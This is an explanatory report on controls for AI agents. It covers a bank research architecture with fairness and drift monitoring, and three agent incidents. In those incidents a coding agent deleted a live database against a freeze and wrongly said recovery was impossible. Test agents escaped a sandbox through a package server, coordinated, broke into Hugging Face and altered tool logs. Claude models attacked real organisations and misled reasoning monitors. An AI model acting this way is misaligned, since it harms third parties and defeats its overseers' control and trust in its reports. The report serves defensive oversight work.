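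A company can use its own documents to measure the model's accuracy. For example, two people and the model could each map the same 50 requirements independently. If the people agree on 45 and the model matches 44 of those, the model is doing well on the clear cases. The other five probably need a lawyer, whether a person or the model writes the first draft. To test rules, the company can replay old payment requests whose correct outcome it knows. NIST advises having other experts review a sample before the full mapping begins, and this advice applies equally when a model produced the sample.

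### Shared objectives across jurisdictions

Banks have to do this mapping in many countries at once. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes an architecture for them called ARIA. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they present ARIA as a research design and don't claim that the bank uses it.

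ARIA starts from a list of control objectives that stay the same in every jurisdiction, such as preventing discrimination and explaining refusals to customers. A separate mapping translates each objective into the terms of the EU AI Act, US fair-lending law, British conduct rules or Singapore's principles for finance. A further check looks for conflicts between the translations and sends them to a person. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. A bank with this structure would have had to revise the American mapping but not the objectives.

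ARIA also attaches evidence and a responsible role to each part of the design. For example, a supervisor would ask whether agents stay within the limits on their authority. The bank would answer with each agent's authorised limits, a log of the decisions the agent passed to people, and a history of changes to its authority. The business unit that runs the agent is accountable, risk and compliance staff advise, and internal audit checks independently. On paper, this fills the gap that *The Authority Resolution Framework* found in the Unified Control Framework. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues themselves warn that a bank could adopt all the documents without the substance.

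### When every agent passes and the group fails

The proposal is more original in addressing what a mapping to single agents can miss. Fair-lending law concerns a bank's overall pattern of decisions, but tests usually cover one model at a time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use a small example to prove that every agent can pass its own check while the bank as a whole breaks a limit on unequal approval rates.

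In the example, two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin credit files, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent lowers its estimate to allow for the uncertainty:

cautious score = estimate − caution × uncertainty.

Take two applicants with the same estimate of 0.60, a caution of 0.3 and a pass mark of 0.45. The simulation described below uses uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65 for the two groups. The scores are then

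0.60 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51 and 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.405.

The applicant with the full file gets the loan and the one with the thin file doesn't. The agent's check tests only whether people with the same cautious score get the same decision. They do, so the agent passes every time, even though the group with thin files gets fewer loans.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on having many agents. A single agent with the same formula would produce the same inequality and pass the same check. It shows that a test of consistency can't guarantee equal approval rates. A better test of each agent would have found the problem here. The case for watching the whole group is stronger when the harm can't be seen in any single agent's record, such as when one agent looks up a supplier's prices and another emails them to a competitor. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list such chains of individually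 valid permissions as a separate kind of failure, but don't simulate it.

In the simulation, 200 lending agents become more cautious over 400 steps in response to shared losses. With only the agents' own checks, the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no agent failed a check. When software monitored the whole population, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess.

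These numbers illustrate a mechanism but can't predict results at a real bank. The agents are formulas, not language models. The setup makes them more cautious at almost every step, so the widening gap is unsurprising. The monitor also receives the exact gap immediately, whereas a real bank might wait months for reliable figures and may not know which group each applicant belongs to. The paper states most of these limits.

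### What population-level monitoring would add

ARIA also includes an early warning for changes that don't yet break any rule. It compares the mix of actions that agents take with the mix the company expects:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2.

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when the two mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose Dana's company expects its agents to pay 90 per cent of invoices directly and hold 10 per cent for approval. If they begin to hold 40 per cent, M₂ falls to about 0.91. M₂ doesn't identify the cause, which could be that suppliers really have changed banks, that somebody is sending false account changes, or that a new model is overcautious.

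In a second simulation, M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became visible, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. Both raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of normal episodes. But de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues had designed the drift so that harmless actions shifted for 70 steps before forbidden ones increased, so a monitor that watches harmless actions was bound to detect it first. They propose field tests against simpler statistics, and suggest registering the hypotheses beforehand and involving outside academics, because a bank that tests its own design has an incentive to report success.

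Dana's company could use the idea without the formula. Suppose it runs several agents that choose between suppliers' quotes, and each marks down suppliers with a short history. Each agent might treat suppliers with equal scores equally while the company as a whole stops buying from new firms. A monthly count of orders placed with new suppliers would reveal this pattern, which would not be obvious from any single agent's log. The count would not help against the email about the changed bank account, because one diverted payment of 480 euros among thousands hardly alters any distribution. The company still needs to check the account number at the gateway.

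## What recent agent incidents show about the controls

Most of the evidence on these controls comes from benchmarks and simulations, which can't harm anyone outside the test, but three cases from 2025 and 2026 involved real systems. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations during other security tests. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, so they don't indicate how often agents in ordinary offices would do such things.

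### Replit and the freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, the agent had instructions to change nothing during a freeze. The agent still ran a command that deleted the production database, which held live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

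Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The agent evidently had access to both environments, and nothing enforced the freeze. Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and restored the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing code.

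The public record is mainly posts and screenshots, which don't establish whose login the agent used or why it ran the command. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but it had also been wrong about the backup, so its explanation is weak evidence.

Dana's company would repeat the mistake if it tested a new version of the purchasing agent on the real payment server with only a prompt telling it not to pay anyone.

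### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text by using one specified flaw in a program. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without open internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents could install software through an internal package server, but that server could fetch material from outside. Permission to install packages also let the agents leave messages for other agents.

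From 8 July, agents used the server as a message board, and some got through it to the internet by exploiting flaws its developer hadn't known about. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, carried out for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

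OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the security test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity brings down the package server; responders find that someone has gained administrator rights, and rebuild it |
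| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI then stopped the test, shut down the research model and removed the package server from that environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

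The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that seemed impossible, and they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks.

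The reports also seem to conflict on the logs. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7 per cent. The statements could refer to different logs, but this isn't clear from either report. The alterations found were small, obvious tests, though Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler ones.

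Their investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators couldn't query the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigation also excluded the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research systems. The main account of those events comes from OpenAI.

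### Claude models in tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude could attack.

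| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's and reached a database | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
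| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | It reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | It eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its security tests that day and found three incidents the next day. It had searched 141,006 test runs but missed some with internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January, so its records had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

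Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude had reason to think everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim as too strong, after researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

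The two accounts also describe the damage by Opus 4.7 differently. In July, Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It also signed an agreement giving METR broader access than OpenAI gave it, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

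### Which controls failed and which worked

The table separates controls that worked from those that were missing, set up wrongly or present only as an instruction. Some entries are inferences, because none of the organisations described its controls in these terms.

| Function | Replit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation | Unclear: the posts don't establish which login the agent used | Set up wrongly: until early July, many agents shared one login for the package server | Missing: nothing checked whether a target's owner had agreed to the test |
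| Permission scoping | Missing: no barrier between development and live data. Instruction only: the freeze | Worked in part: network controls refused a direct connection. Set up wrongly: the package server offered a way around them | Set up wrongly: the internet connection was open. Instruction only: the statement that there was none |
| Oversight | Missing: no enforced approval before deletion. Worked: restoring the data afterwards | Set up wrongly: alerts reached staff, but the tests continued or resumed | Missing: nobody monitored the runs closely enough to stop them |
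| Logging | Unclear: no complete log is public | Worked in part: investigators could reconstruct most events, but some records were missing or altered | Worked in part: transcripts revealed the incidents months later |
| Responsibility through controls | Missing: Replit took on the separation of databases only afterwards | Missing: no clear rule on who had to escalate the warnings and stop the tests | Missing: neither company made sure that the environment was closed |

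The failures in the last row are the easiest to overlook. Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other had closed the connection. At OpenAI, responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of its significance when the tests resumed. Better software would have helped in both cases, but someone also needed to be responsible for checking the isolation and have the authority to keep the tests from running until it worked.

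The instruction in the Claude tests was worse than an unenforced rule like the one given to Replit's agent, because it falsely described Claude's surroundings. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That is plausible for Opus 4.7, which attacked less often in reruns with added clues that it lacked authorisation. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which kept going when the evidence of real harm became stronger.

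At least one outside control also worked. The public software library's security system removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, which limited the damage, but 15 systems had already run it.

### What might have prevented or limited the damage

The following entries are judgements about what might have happened, not findings from the investigations.

| Safeguard | Replit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
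|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced separation from live or outside systems | Probably prevented the deletion | Limited the attack, and perhaps prevented it if the package server had no outside connection | Probably prevented all four incidents |
| Approval before deletion or contact with a new outside system | Prevented it if Lemkin read the request | Limited it, but agents could avoid the gate by using an unknown flaw | Prevented or limited them if the gate covered every connection |
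| A live monitor that can stop a run | Little effect on a single fast command | Limited it, and perhaps prevented the break-in | Limited them |
| A log that the agent can't alter | Only recorded it | Only recorded it, though more reliably | Only recorded them |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of these possibilities by running newer safeguards on records of the incidents. OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, Codex's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and that the security filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

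Both companies knew what the attacks looked like when they ran these tests, so the results may be too favourable. An alert also doesn't stop an agent by itself. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue.

A more troubling result is that Anthropic's new offline reasoning monitors failed to flag the Mythos 5 run. The model kept writing that its surroundings weren't real, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Auto mode's reviewer, as Anthropic described it earlier, doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it in this way. A company that wants to monitor both actions and reasoning should therefore use a separate monitor for each and let either one stop the agent.

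Letting the agents give up might also have helped. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. If Dana's agent can't pay an invoice within its limits, it should be able to report that and stop, without a penalty for not completing the job.

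### When an agent can defeat correct rules

A sceptic could argue that permission rules matter little once agents can find unknown flaws in the software that enforces them. A decision point can refuse only the requests that reach it. At OpenAI, the network controls correctly refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server. A stricter rule at the same network boundary might not have stopped it.

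The number of agents makes this worse. Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's success is enough for all of them. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a sandbox that holds in a test with one agent may fail with a thousand, and why blocking communication between agents is a security control, apart from its effects on how teams share responsibility.

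The objection fits the other cases much less well. Replit's agent deleted the database without exploiting an unknown flaw. The Claude models got out through an open connection and, according to Anthropic's July report, found no complex vulnerabilities. Ordinary permission rules, set up correctly, would probably have prevented both incidents. Even at OpenAI, the agents benefited from a shared login, a server with an outside connection and weeks of missed warnings.

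OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, since an agent may defeat any one of them. If one administrator login can change both the sandbox and the firewall, an agent that steals that login defeats both. For Dana's company, a limit in the payment gateway and another at the bank are better than two limits that the same login can change.

The model's own behaviour is one of these layers. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used in Codex cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, as many as seven might still have joined, and one could have been enough to do serious damage.

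Removing accidental connections also doesn't help when an agent needs a connection for its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. In such a test, the operator has to limit which systems the agent can contact and what it can do to them.

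### Incident response and notice to third parties

NIST, NSA and CISA address many of these failures in their October guidance. They advise operators to limit agents' access, restrict communication between agents and, where possible, allow network connections only to listed destinations. Operators should also state the scope of the task in their instructions, assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and have a way to stop agents quickly.

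Much of the guidance is about what operators should do. They should decide how to rate an incident's severity before one happens, hold drills and work with independent auditors. They should also investigate near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. After an incident, they should preserve evidence, stop the activity and verify containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Requiring someone to try to break the repaired environment before any test restarts might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

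If Dana's agent paid a stranger because of the supplier's email, the payment wouldn't count as a control incident under the guidance, because an attacker had prompted it. It could still be a cybersecurity incident. An unauthorised payment that nobody had prompted could count as a control incident. In either case, Dana's company would need to stop further payments and call the bank without waiting for the classification.

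Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, presented the guidance as a list of practices for organisations dealing with rogue AI agents. In a TechRadar opinion piece on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

One of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another part recommends that operators set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But because the practices are voluntary, a company that an agent has attacked can't use them to demand logs or prompt notice. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines don't give the company that power either, because they concern reports to authorities.

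The incidents support Parnes's concern. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the attack itself. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents might be responsible until 20 July, nine days after they had first run code there. Anthropic notified the organisations in its first three incidents on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything, and without Anthropic's review they might never have learned that somebody had been in their systems.

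Notice also helps establish what happened. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had incomplete evidence, and they connected their investigations by comparing stolen login details and an outside account that appeared in both companies' records. A useful notice would therefore include the times, the systems and logins involved, any data taken or changed, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings. That would help outsiders learn from incidents, but an investigation that takes weeks can't replace an early warning to the victim.

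Dana's company could have to make such a call or could receive one. If its agent sent one supplier's prices to a competitor, the supplier would probably have no way to find out unless the company told it. The company needs to decide beforehand who would call the supplier, and let that person do so before the investigation is complete.
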